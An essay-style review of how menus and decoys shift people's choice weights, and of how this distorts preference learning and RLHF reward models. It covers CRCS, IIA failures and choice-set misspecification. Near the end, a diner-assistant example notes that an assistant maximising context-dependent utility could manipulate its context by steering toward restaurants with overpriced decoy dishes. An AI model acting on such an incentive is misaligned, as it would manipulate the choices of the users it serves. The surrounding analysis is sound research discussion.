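The model also sometimes wrongly predicts the effect of an option that people can see but not choose. It predicts that such an option makes people less likely to choose a similar but worse one, as happened in the lottery experiment by Soltani and colleagues. In a study of consumer choices that Howes and colleagues review, the unavailable option often had the opposite effect. Of 262 participants, 79 reliably moved towards the similar option and only 27 moved away from it.

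*Learning What to Want* defends a rival view, in which people have no stable values to uncover and instead construct their values from the options on offer. It argues that if people learned something about a stable value from a decoy, they would remember it when offered the original pair again, but decoys affect people's choices repeatedly. Howes and colleagues' model can accommodate this because it starts afresh with every choice, but it then has to assume that people forget what they learned from the previous set of options.

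### Working backwards from choices to weights

Howes and colleagues' simulations of choices between gambles used between one and fifty billion random samples, at about 20 minutes per billion on a desktop computer. The analyst already knows the formula for a gamble's expected value, but someone trying to learn preferences doesn't know the weights and would have to repeat the simulation for every candidate set of them.

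De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, found a way round this. In their version, the person makes two kinds of noisy observation:

- a calculated utility for each option, drawn from a normal distribution around the true utility u_i with standard deviation σ
- a comparison of each pair of options on each feature, with the result "lower", "higher" or "about equal"

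Two values of feature k count as about equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance τ_k. With probability ε, the person picks one of the three results at random instead of observing the correct one.

The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility given all these observations. Working out that expectation means averaging over every menu that could have produced them, because the person in the model never sees the exact features. The analyst has a further problem. The menu and the choice are on record, but the observations in the person's head are not, so the analyst has to average over those as well:

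Pr(i from C) = ∫ 1[i has the highest expected utility given o] · p(o | C, θ, σ, ε, τ) do

Here o stands for all the noisy observations, and 1[…] equals one if the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Neither average has a usable formula, so De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate them:

1. Draw weights, noise levels and a menu at random, calculate the true utilities, and generate noisy observations.
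2. Train one network to predict the true utilities from the observations, the weights and the noise levels. Minimising its squared error pushes its output towards the expected utility.
3. Simulate choices by always taking the option that this network rates highest.
4. Train another network to predict the simulated choices from the menu, the weights and the noise levels. Its output approximates Pr(i from C).

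The network from the last step is called the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate, or CRCS. Training it requires no human choices. The analyst then supplies real menus and choices, and adjusts the weights and noise levels to make the observed choices as likely as possible. In a check with gambles, the first network ranked three expected utilities in the same order as the original simulation 92% of the time.

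In CRCS, people compare options one feature at a time, so high prices on a menu cannot change the weight on quality. De Peuter and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, LC-CRCS, which replaces θ with the linear context logit's θ + A x_C before the network calculates the choice probabilities. This gives up part of the original idea, because the weights again shift with the menu and the base weights again depend on where the analyst puts zero.

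### Predicting choices in four datasets

De Peuter and colleagues compared the models on four sets of human choices, using a linear utility throughout:

- **Hotels.** Each person made one choice among three hotels, described by price and rating. The menus were designed to produce attraction, compromise and similarity effects.
- **Voting districts.** These are the pairwise judgements of compactness that Tomlinson and Benson used, with six measures of shape.
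- **Cars.** These choices come from the survey about alternative-fuel vehicles.
- **Rentals.** People ranked three properties by value for money, and the top-ranked one counted as the choice. Everyone answered many questions, so De Peuter and colleagues could fit each person separately.

The table gives the total negative log-likelihood on held-out choices, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Bradley–Terry or conditional logit | Bower and Balzano | Linear context logit | CRCS | Hybrid |
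|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,416 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rentals | 103,669 | 103,711 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The hybrid predicted choices significantly better than the three existing models on hotels, districts and rentals, but the gains were modest. Compared with fixed weights, the best model assigned the actual choice a probability about 6% higher for hotels and 2 to 3% higher in the other datasets. Adding the linear context term to CRCS did not improve predictions for hotels.

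For cars, the linear context logit did best, although its lead over CRCS was not significant. De Peuter and colleagues blame the training data. The survey adjusted the cars to each participant, for example by stating prices relative to income, and the researchers couldn't generate realistic new menus, so the networks had to learn from the survey's menus alone. The survey also offered people vehicles like those they planned to buy, which may have helped the linear context logit, since a context matrix can absorb that pattern. However, the hybrid also has a context matrix, and it did worse than CRCS.

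CRCS and the hybrid are also harder to fit than the linear context logit, whose convex likelihood has no poor local optima. De Peuter and colleagues fitted both models from up to 50 different starting points and kept the best result. On one held-out portion of each of the four datasets, single runs of either model did no better on average than the linear context logit.

The linear utility limits what the comparisons can explain. The middle gamble came out ahead earlier because its value was a chance multiplied by a prize. If utility were instead the sum of two evenly spread features, the same ordering would give all three options the same expected utility, so the ordering alone would not produce a compromise effect.

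### A test of the utility itself

A model can predict choices better without having found what people value. The district data allow a more direct test, because small groups of people had also ranked six larger sets of districts by compactness. De Peuter and colleagues fitted each model to the pairwise choices, used the fitted utility to rank the districts in those six sets, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

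Three of the models needed regularization to give sensible results, so the table shows τ with and without it. The last column gives the better τ as the share of pairs ranked in the same order.

| Model | τ without regularization | τ with regularization | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.162 | – | 58% |
| Bower and Balzano | 0.217 | – | 61% |
| Linear context logit | −0.36 | 0.286 | 64% |
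| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.622 | 81% |
| Hybrid | −0.04 | 0.525 | 76% |

CRCS predicted the held-out pairs worse than the linear context logit did, but its utility agreed far better with the rankings. An analyst choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the model with the worse utility. This result is the study's best evidence that modelling how people compare options can help recover what they value.

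It is also fragile, since without regularization all three more elaborate models did worse than Bradley–Terry, and their rankings tended to run opposite to the correct order. De Peuter and colleagues tuned the regularization on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the average. They report p < 0.001, but a Wilcoxon test on six pairs can't give a two-sided p below 0.03. They repeated the fitting 25 times from different starting points, and the test presumably counted those repeats as independent evidence.

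For CRCS, the regularization nearly determined the noise parameters. It held ε near 0.001 and σ very close to 25, although utilities typically differ by only a few units. Under the exact model, calculations this noisy would be almost useless, and people would choose based on the comparisons alone. The network may not match the exact model at this σ, because the training distribution listed for this task almost never produces values above 5.

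De Peuter and colleagues think regularization was necessary because participants had slightly different ideas of compactness, which a single set of weights can't capture. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik, who collected the data, suggest another reason in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness* (2021). They found that people ranking districts agreed closely with one another and with their own earlier answers, whereas the method of paired comparisons "completely fails in our application". If so, the rankings, which De Peuter and colleagues call noisy, are a better benchmark than they assume, but the pairs are a poor source for recovering a utility.

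The comparison may also disadvantage the linear context logit. With only two options, part of its context matrix is indistinguishable from a fixed, curved utility, and ranking districts by the base weights alone omits that part. Everyone saw two districts at a time, with no decoys, so CRCS's advantage must come from how it models the comparison of features rather than from any effect of a third option.

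### Twenty-five questions per person

A system that learns someone's preferences usually has to work from answers to only a few questions. De Peuter and colleagues simulated this limit with the rental data, using 75 participants who had each answered between 530 and 1,060 questions. At each step, the program chose the question expected to be most informative about the person's weights and noise levels, looked up the recorded answer, and updated its estimates. It stopped after 25 questions, and the researchers used the remaining answers for testing.

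Both CRCS and the hybrid predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the other models from the first question onwards, and the hybrid did better than CRCS. The linear context logit had been nearly as accurate with hundreds of answers per person, but it was much less accurate with 25 because it has to learn the context effects that are built into CRCS.

The rental task could also have tested the recovered weights. Participants were told to judge value by the difference between the rent and what they had earlier said the property was worth, so anyone following the instructions should give the two amounts equal and opposite weights. De Peuter and colleagues report only how well the models predicted choices.

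Their method is still too slow to use with a person waiting. The hybrid took about 40 hours per participant to run the 25 steps on two processor cores, compared with 8 seconds for Bradley–Terry. Each pair of networks also works for only one menu size, so a shop that shows three products on one page and four on another would need two pairs.

De Peuter and colleagues also tried CRCS on three design problems: the front structure of a car, a drainage network and routes for synthesising molecules. For the car and the drainage network, its recommendations became good after about ten questions. But the designers were simulated and their choices came from CRCS itself, so these trials show only that the method can recover the weights of someone who chooses exactly as it assumes.

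### Other models of imperfect choosers

Several later studies also separate what people want from how they decide, but make different assumptions about how they decide. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people consider only whether a patient has any dependents, so one child counts as much as four. The model learns a rule of this kind for each feature and applies these rules before comparing the patients. It predicted choices at least as well as earlier models. The rules applied to one patient don't depend on who the other patient is, so the model explains some departures from linear weights without any context effect.

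*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) keeps a person's preferences fixed and lets the importance of each feature vary with context, much as the linear context logit does. Someone teaching a robot may care more about its distance from the stove when the stove is hot, though their wish for safety is the same. Twelve people successfully taught a robot this way. But the context is the robot's surroundings, which the robot can observe separately from the options, so the method doesn't address how the menu of options affects the weights.

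Response times can supply information that choices lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence at an average rate v, which reflects the difference in utility, and answers when the total reaches b or −b. The probability of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

which depends only on the product of b and v. A cautious person with b = 2 and v = 0.5 and a hasty person with b = 1 and v = 1 both choose the better option 88% of the time. The cautious one takes four times as long on average, so the times reveal that their preference is weaker. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a system given only a few of a new person's choices as examples can't always adapt to that person's weights, and that response times remove the obstacle.

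A simpler approach is to trust some choices less than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes β, a number that multiplies the difference in utility, for comparisons where bias is likely. Lowering β reduces a doubtful choice's influence on the estimated weights, but it can't correct a choice that a decoy has reversed, because the choice still counts in favour of the chosen option for any positive β.

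All these methods depend on the assumed decision process being roughly right. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the problem explicit for language models playing games over several rounds. The value of a move depends on what the player expects its partner to do next, so players with the same preferences can make different moves if their expectations differ. An analyst who assumes the wrong expectations may infer the wrong preferences.

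The researchers behind CRCS have since moved towards assistants that work with people over time. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models users whose memory is limited. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a design or a piece of code. A user may reject a large change because it is bad or because it is too much work to check, so the probability of acceptance is

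1 / (1 + exp(−κ(ΔV − ρ·g(d))))

where ΔV is how much better the user would find the result, d is the size of the change, g(d) is how much harder that makes it to check, ρ is how much this difficulty puts the user off, and κ is how decisively the user responds. In one of their examples, ΔV = d, g(d) = d², ρ = 0.5 and κ = 1. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the assistant learns most about ρ from a change of about size 3, which the user accepts only about 18% of the time. An assistant that makes only suggestions it expects the user to accept will therefore be slow to learn why the user rejects the others. Zhu and colleagues have so far tested this only on simulated users.

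## What reward models for AI systems learn from such choices

Most chatbot developers use a far simpler model of choice than CRCS. They show annotators a prompt and some responses, usually two, and ask which is best. They then train a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y), by minimising

−(sum over all choices of log[exp(r(y)) / (sum over y′ in C of exp(r(y′)))])

where C is the set of responses on offer and y is the one the annotator chose. Finally, they adjust the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, describe this as the standard approach to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

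The loss is the negative log-likelihood of a conditional logit, with the score r(y) in place of θ·x. In some reward models, r is also a weighted sum of features. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), for example, describes each response by a rubric and fits one set of weights to rankings of several responses. More often, r is a neural network.

### When the learned preference changes sign

Suppose annotators judge responses only by how detailed they are, and their weight on detail follows the linear context logit with θ = 1 and A = −0.5. The annotators want more detail when the responses on offer are terse and less when the responses are long-winded. The table shows their choices from two sets of three responses.

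| Detail of the three responses | Average | Weight on detail | Share choosing each |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 9.0%, 24.5%, 66.5% |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | −0.5 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% |

A fixed-weight reward model trained on the first set learns a weight of 1, so the chatbot learns to add detail. Trained on the second set, the model learns a weight of −0.5, and the chatbot learns to leave detail out. With equal numbers of choices from both sets, the estimate is 0.19, which matches neither set's weight. The estimate is negative if fewer than about 36% of the choices come from the first set. Collecting more choices in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise, but it still depends on those proportions.

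Annotators often compare responses written by the chatbot being trained, so training can cause the reversal. An early version might write terse responses, and the reward model would learn to give detailed responses higher scores. Once the updated chatbot's responses average 3, annotators would favour brevity in a new round of choices. The developer might conclude that the annotators had changed their minds.

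### What a curved reward can absorb

A neural reward model can learn a curve whose slope varies. When annotators compare pairs, their shifting weight leads to the same choices as the fixed utility u(x) = x − 0.25x², as in the dessert example. The slope of this utility is 1 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 3, so a network that learns it can predict choices both between terse responses and between long-winded ones.

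However, the network needs data that show the bend. If every pair has an average close to 0, a straight line with a slope of 1 fits almost perfectly, and the data contain little evidence that extra detail stops helping at 2. A chatbot trained to follow that line would keep adding detail well past the point where annotators want less.

The curve also fails when annotators choose from three responses. As with the desserts, adding a third response can reverse the preference between the first two, but a reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, regardless of the other responses on offer. When responses have several features, single scores can fail even for choices between pairs, because part of the context matrix can produce circular preferences that no scores can reproduce.

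### From two responses to four

Xu and colleagues showed that reward models can go badly wrong with larger sets of options, even when nobody's weights shift. Their experiment used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, looking for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time.

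The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the pairs identified the preferred answer in about 70% of new pairs. When Xu and colleagues trained it on the sets of four, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher.

The three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30%. A logit model gives higher scores to answers with larger shares, so it scores the GPT-3.5 answer above each GPT-4 answer. As with the sweet desserts, mixed tastes and similar options are enough to violate IIA.

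Starting with a good chatbot can make matters worse. Suppose 60% of people like only one type of response and 40% like only the other, and the chatbot already writes the popular type 80% of the time. If annotators choose from four responses, the popular type makes up 66% of the responses in sets that contain both types, but annotators choose it only 60% of the time. The reward model therefore scores it lower than the other type. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the tuned chatbot stops producing the popular type. The same happens with direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot on choices without a separate reward model.

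Xu and colleagues suggest splitting each choice from a larger set into pairs, which they think might be more robust. In their example, this wouldn't help if the winner were counted as beating each of the other three answers. In 100 sets, the GPT-3.5 answer would win 30 times, giving it 90 pairwise wins over GPT-4 answers. GPT-4 answers would win 70 times, but this would give them only 70 pairwise wins over the GPT-3.5 answer. The reward model would learn the same wrong scores. Full rankings would solve the problem, provided that people who want an informative answer rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 one, because each GPT-4 answer would then beat it 70 times in 100.

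Some methods fail even when people choose between just two responses, because they treat the chatbot's probability of writing a response as the response's reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that the chatbot can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can word in 100 ways. Matching people's choices requires making each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second. The first idea then appears in 13% of the chatbot's responses. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, since there are more ways to word them.

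### Rewards that allow for similar responses

Later work has tried to make rewards less sensitive to similar responses. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding copies of existing responses to the data should leave the learned reward unchanged. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses a wider range of choice models to train language models on choices from larger sets of responses, including rankings of only the best few.

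*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) drops IIA by allowing the random parts of different responses' utilities to rise and fall together. It shows that choices between two responses can't reveal these correlations. For example, suppose three responses are equally good on average and two of them are nearly identical. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all three were unrelated. Only a choice among all three reveals the difference, because the two near-copies then share about half the choices and the third response gets the other half.

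A response's score can depend on the other responses in the dataset even when people compare only two at a time. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count. If every pair is equally common, this is the same as ranking them by their average win rate against the others.

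Suppose 60% of annotators rank response B first, R second and G last, and the other 40% rank R first, G second and B last. B beats R in 60% of comparisons. But R always beats G, while B beats G only 60% of the time, so R's average win rate is 70% and B's is 60%. Including G in the data reverses the ranking of B and R, even though annotators compared only two responses at a time and their preferences never changed.

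*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found such a reversal in a simulation. RLHF nearly always produced B when B and R were the only alternatives, but nearly always produced R once G was added. The paper also tested a maximal lottery, which picks responses at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other way of picking would, on average, win more majority votes against it than it would lose. The maximal lottery produced B both with and without G.

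*VALUEFLOW* (2026) defends the usual models by arguing that fitting one utility to all the comparisons together smooths out context effects and violations of IIA. This is reasonable if context pushes different choices in random directions. But in the example about detail, all the choices from the same set shift in the same direction, so the fitted weight still depends on how often annotators saw each set.

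### Tests with near-copies and decoys

Real judges treat similar responses as much weaker substitutes than Xu and colleagues' example assumes. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had four AI judges choose among three answers to each of 200 prompts. In some sets, two answers came from closely related models, such as different versions or sizes of the same model. In others, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models.

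With the relative present, the log-odds of the outside answer over the original were 0.10 higher on average. They would have been 0.69 higher if the relative had copied the original answer exactly and split its votes. The average shift within each prompt was only 0.03, which could be chance, although two judges showed a clear effect. In a separate dataset of ratings by 1,396 people, the effect was clear only for two versions of Anthropic's Claude 2.

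Bakshi and colleagues also found a discrepancy in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. The larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of votes that weren't ties, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. People may agree more easily on which of two similar answers is better because there are fewer differences to disagree about. Reward models often learn from comparisons between two responses by the same chatbot, but it is unclear whether this discrepancy affects them, because they score individual responses to a prompt, not models across many prompts.

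Published studies do not seem to have tested whether a dominated decoy changes which of two responses human annotators or AI judges prefer. The closest study is *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026), which tested Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of possible labels for a text. Adding a label similar to the strongest wrong answer raised the log-odds of the correct label over that wrong answer by 0.10. This is a similarity effect; an attraction effect would have lowered the log-odds. But the added labels were not clearly worse versions of the wrong answers, as dominated decoys would be, and choosing a correct label is a different task from judging which response is better.

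Even an option that is hardly ever chosen can change the odds between the others. When Rajput and colleagues added an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability, the odds between the other two shifted by more than the normal variation between runs. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives a similar example with a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which had received little probability, reduced the odds of "very important" over "not very important" from 12:1 to 5:1.

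Frederick and colleagues found that decoys work mainly when features are presented as numbers. This suggests that annotators who read whole responses might be less susceptible to decoys than judges who compare tables of rubric scores.

### When the system assumes the wrong options

In most chatbot comparisons, the developer knows which responses the annotator saw, but in other settings the system has to guess which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

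Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the person could have chosen the best option and by how the robot's assumed set of options differs from the real one. They simulated 24 cases of each type, in which a robot used a person's chosen route to learn how to cross a grid containing lava. Regret is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's real options, so a negative value means the error helped.

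| Type | Who has the best option in their set | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Both | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Both | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only the robot | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only the robot | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

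Leaving options out tended to make the robot overconfident about the person's preferences, and adding options tended to make it underconfident. The regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the two sets turns one error into the other without changing the route the person chooses. If both errors are equally likely, the expected regret is zero.

B3 can be much worse because the person's choice may be the worst option in the robot's set. In one case, the person could choose between only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set included shorter routes with less lava but none that was worse, so the robot inferred that the person liked both long routes and lava. Cases this bad were uncommon. The median regret was zero for every type, and a few extreme cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7, account for much of B3's average.

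Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes B3 less likely. This isn't always safe, since the robot in the peanut example went wrong by assuming an option that the shopper hadn't noticed.

If weights shift with the options, using the wrong choice set can also distort the correction for context. Suppose a person with θ = 1 and A = −0.5 chooses from options with an average feature value of 3, so their weight is 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. A system that uses the correct A but an average of 0 would estimate θ as −0.5, which has the wrong sign.

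### When circumstances change a feature's importance

A robot's distance from a stove matters more when the stove is hot. To capture this, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues adjust the features and keep the weights fixed:

R(s) = sum over features i of θ_i·φ′_i(s)

Here, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and φ′_i(s) is a calibrated feature that a small neural network calculates from the original feature and the state. When the stove is cold, the calibrated distance to it should be the same wherever the robot is, so moving further away earns no reward.

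The method learns each calibrated feature from what Forsey-Smerek and colleagues call contextual feature queries. A person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as keeping its distance from a laptop. The person might choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug close to the laptop. If the feature is distance from a stove that is off in both states, the person would say there is no difference. The method then learns the weights θ from answers to ordinary questions about which state the person prefers.

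In simulations of a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 queries, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 questions each method first used to learn its features. The comparison also favours calibrated features because the simulated people's rewards had exactly the form the method assumes.

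Twelve people then taught the robot how far to keep a utensil from a person and from a stove, answering 100 contextual queries about each. Without knowing which version was which, they rated the calibrated features above the original ones, even when the calibrated features had been trained on only 25 answers. Ratings levelled off after 50 answers. Participants disagreed about how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person: six shared a broadly similar preference, and the other six had five different ones. All twelve evaluated the learned features in a graphical interface, so the study doesn't show how well a robot would act on them.

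The stove's heat is part of the state, so the calibrated reward is still a fixed utility over states. A flexible reward model could learn the same reward from enough ordinary comparisons, and the main benefit of the special queries is that they require less data.

### Changing how people are asked

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often construct their preferences on the spot, so the way a developer asks may affect the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to use this influence to make people's answers fit the preference model that a learning algorithm assumes.

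In one study, people learned the rules of a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared short sections of different paths. One model of their choices assumes they prefer the section that earns more points, while another assumes they prefer the section with better decisions, even if most of the benefit comes later.

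Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards each model. They displayed the relevant score for each path, trained people to calculate it, or changed the question. They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for points, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for decisions, and "Which path do you prefer?" as the control.

| Change | Intended basis for choices | Significant shift in choices | Better learned reward |
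|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Show the score | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Train people | Points | Yes | No |
| Train people | Decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a new game | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a new game | Decisions | No | Yes |
| Change the question | Points | Yes | Yes |
| Change the question | Decisions | No | Yes |

The last column is a judgement based on graphs of how often the learned rewards led to near-optimal play. Each condition had only nine or ten people, except in the tests that displayed scores. Displaying the score isn't practical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward the system is supposed to learn. Fatigue may explain the failure to shift people towards judging decisions in the new game, since those participants reported more trouble concentrating.

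Changing the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to direct attention to where each path led. Choices moved significantly towards the model based on good decisions, but not significantly towards the model the question was meant to favour.

None of these experiments varied the other options on offer. They also gave everyone the same reward to pursue, so the researchers could check whether the algorithm had learned it. When people judge chatbot responses by their own tastes, asking a question that makes their answers fit the model better may just replace one influence on those answers with another.

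AI judges can score each option without seeing the others, but this can make them less accurate. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding more labels had almost no effect on the relative scores. But the label with the highest score was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than when Jev chose from the whole list.

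## Which weights count as a person's stable preference

If a person's weights change with the options on offer, the developer of an assistant that chooses on their behalf has to decide which weights the assistant should use. A single fitted model can supply several candidates, so fitting a better model won't determine which to use.

### A diner and three dishes

Suppose a diner's weight on each point of quality is always 1, while the weight on each $10 of price follows a linear context logit:

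−4 + 0.05 × (the menu's average price in dollars)

A restaurant serves pasta for $20, fish for $30 and lobster for $100, with quality ratings of 5, 7 and 9. The fish costs $10 more than the pasta and is two points better, so the diner is more likely to choose the fish than the pasta when the price weight is closer to zero than −2. That happens when the menu's average price is above $40. With all three dishes on the menu, the average is $50, the weight is −1.5, and the diner picks the fish 62% of the time and rarely orders the lobster. When the lobster sells out, the average falls to $25, the weight becomes −2.75 and the diner picks the fish only 32% of the time.

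Tonight all three dishes are available, and the diner asks an assistant to order.

| Weights the assistant uses | Weight on $10 | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, with prices measured from $0 | −4 | Pasta |
| Base weights, with prices measured from $45 | −1.75 | Fish |
| Average over the diner's usual menus (average price $30) | −2.5 | Pasta |
| Average over every menu in a delivery app (average price $45) | −1.75 | Fish |
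| Weights on a neutral menu of just pasta and fish | −2.75 | Pasta |
| Latent weights, if the diner is a relative thinker | Between −2 and −8 | Pasta |
| Weights on tonight's menu | −1.5 | Fish |
| None, because no stable preference exists | – | Ask the diner |

Using base weights, an average or a neutral menu means picking an average price and reading the weight off the same line. The assistant orders pasta if that price is below $40 and fish if it is above. Base weights have the weakest claim to be the stable preference, because they depend on where the analyst puts zero. An average at least describes how the diner chooses across many menus, but it depends on which menus someone decides to include. Adding enough cheap restaurants to the app would lower the average price and switch the order from fish to pasta.

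Using a neutral menu avoids that problem, but we need to define "neutral". Few restaurants serve only two dishes, so a menu of just pasta and fish is not obviously neutral, even though leaving out a lobster that nobody orders seems reasonable. The price weight also depends on which two dishes are offered. It is −2.75 for pasta and fish, but −0.75 for fish and lobster.

A psychological model can give a reason to trust one choice over another, but two models can support different choices. Suppose the diner is a relative thinker, so that a wide range of prices makes each dollar count for less, with w = 1/√Δ as before. Any fixed price weight between −2 and −8 would then lead the diner to choose pasta from two dishes and fish from three. Every weight in that range favours pasta, so the assistant orders pasta and treats the lobster's influence as a distortion. In the model by Howes and colleagues,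 people who can't judge an option precisely learn something from each extra option, so the choice of fish from the longer menu may be better informed.

Tonight's weights match what the diner would most likely do, but using them lets the restaurant steer the assistant by listing a $100 lobster. The problem is worse if the assistant also chooses the restaurant, because the utility of the diner's best dish is 2.5 with the lobster on the menu and −0.5 without it. An assistant that maximised this utility would seek out restaurants with overpriced lobster. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that any system with context-dependent rewards has this kind of incentive to manipulate its context.

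Choice data don't justify comparing utilities between menus, because adding 10 to the utility of every dish on one menu wouldn't change any choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose systems that rank outcomes within each context but not between contexts. That would remove the incentive, but the assistant couldn't say which restaurant is better.

### The argument for removing the menu's influence

The case for serving a latent utility has three premises:

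1. People have a latent utility that ranks options the same way on every menu.
2. The menu affects what people choose but leaves that utility unchanged.
3. Acting for people means serving that utility.

If all of them hold, an assistant should estimate the utility, remove the lobster's influence and order the dish that scores highest. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this approach preference purification. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) finds it throughout behavioural economics. Salience theory, for example, assumes that a rational buyer would use constant weights, so it treats any influence of the menu on the weights as a distortion.

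The approach works well when one option is objectively better. Some energy companies sell the same electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity, so it is hardly controversial to call these choices mistakes, whereas neither pasta nor fish is objectively better than the other.

### Whether a latent utility exists

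When someone's choices are inconsistent, we can't tell from the choices alone which one is wrong. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who owned the mug and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the mistake might be that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

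Defenders of purification often say that the right choice is the one the person would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with a thought experiment. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he cannot calculate how to trade health against enjoyment. He may conclude that neither option is better overall and still feel drawn to the more prominent one. Infante and colleagues see no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it.

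If a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held that ranking all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent" inside each person, with complete and consistent preferences that psychology merely obstructs. Nobody has explained how such an agent would arrive at its preferences.

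*The Econ within or the Econ above* replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purified preferences are the ones a person would have if their attitudes were coherent, whether or not any process in their head produces them. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone doesn't determine which dish the diner prefers, since always preferring pasta and always preferring fish are both coherent.

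Reflection may not uncover a hidden preference either. Leonard Savage, who developed a set of axioms for rational choice under uncertainty, found that his choices between gambles violated them. He redescribed the gambles as lotteries with numbered tickets, reconsidered which he preferred, and reversed one of his choices. Infante and colleagues accept that this made his preferences consistent, but see no reason to think it was the only correct way to make them consistent.

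The best evidence that choices can reveal a latent utility is the voting-district test, in which a utility fitted to pairwise choices agreed well with separate rankings. But people largely agree about which districts are compact, so compactness is more like a matter of fact than a personal taste.

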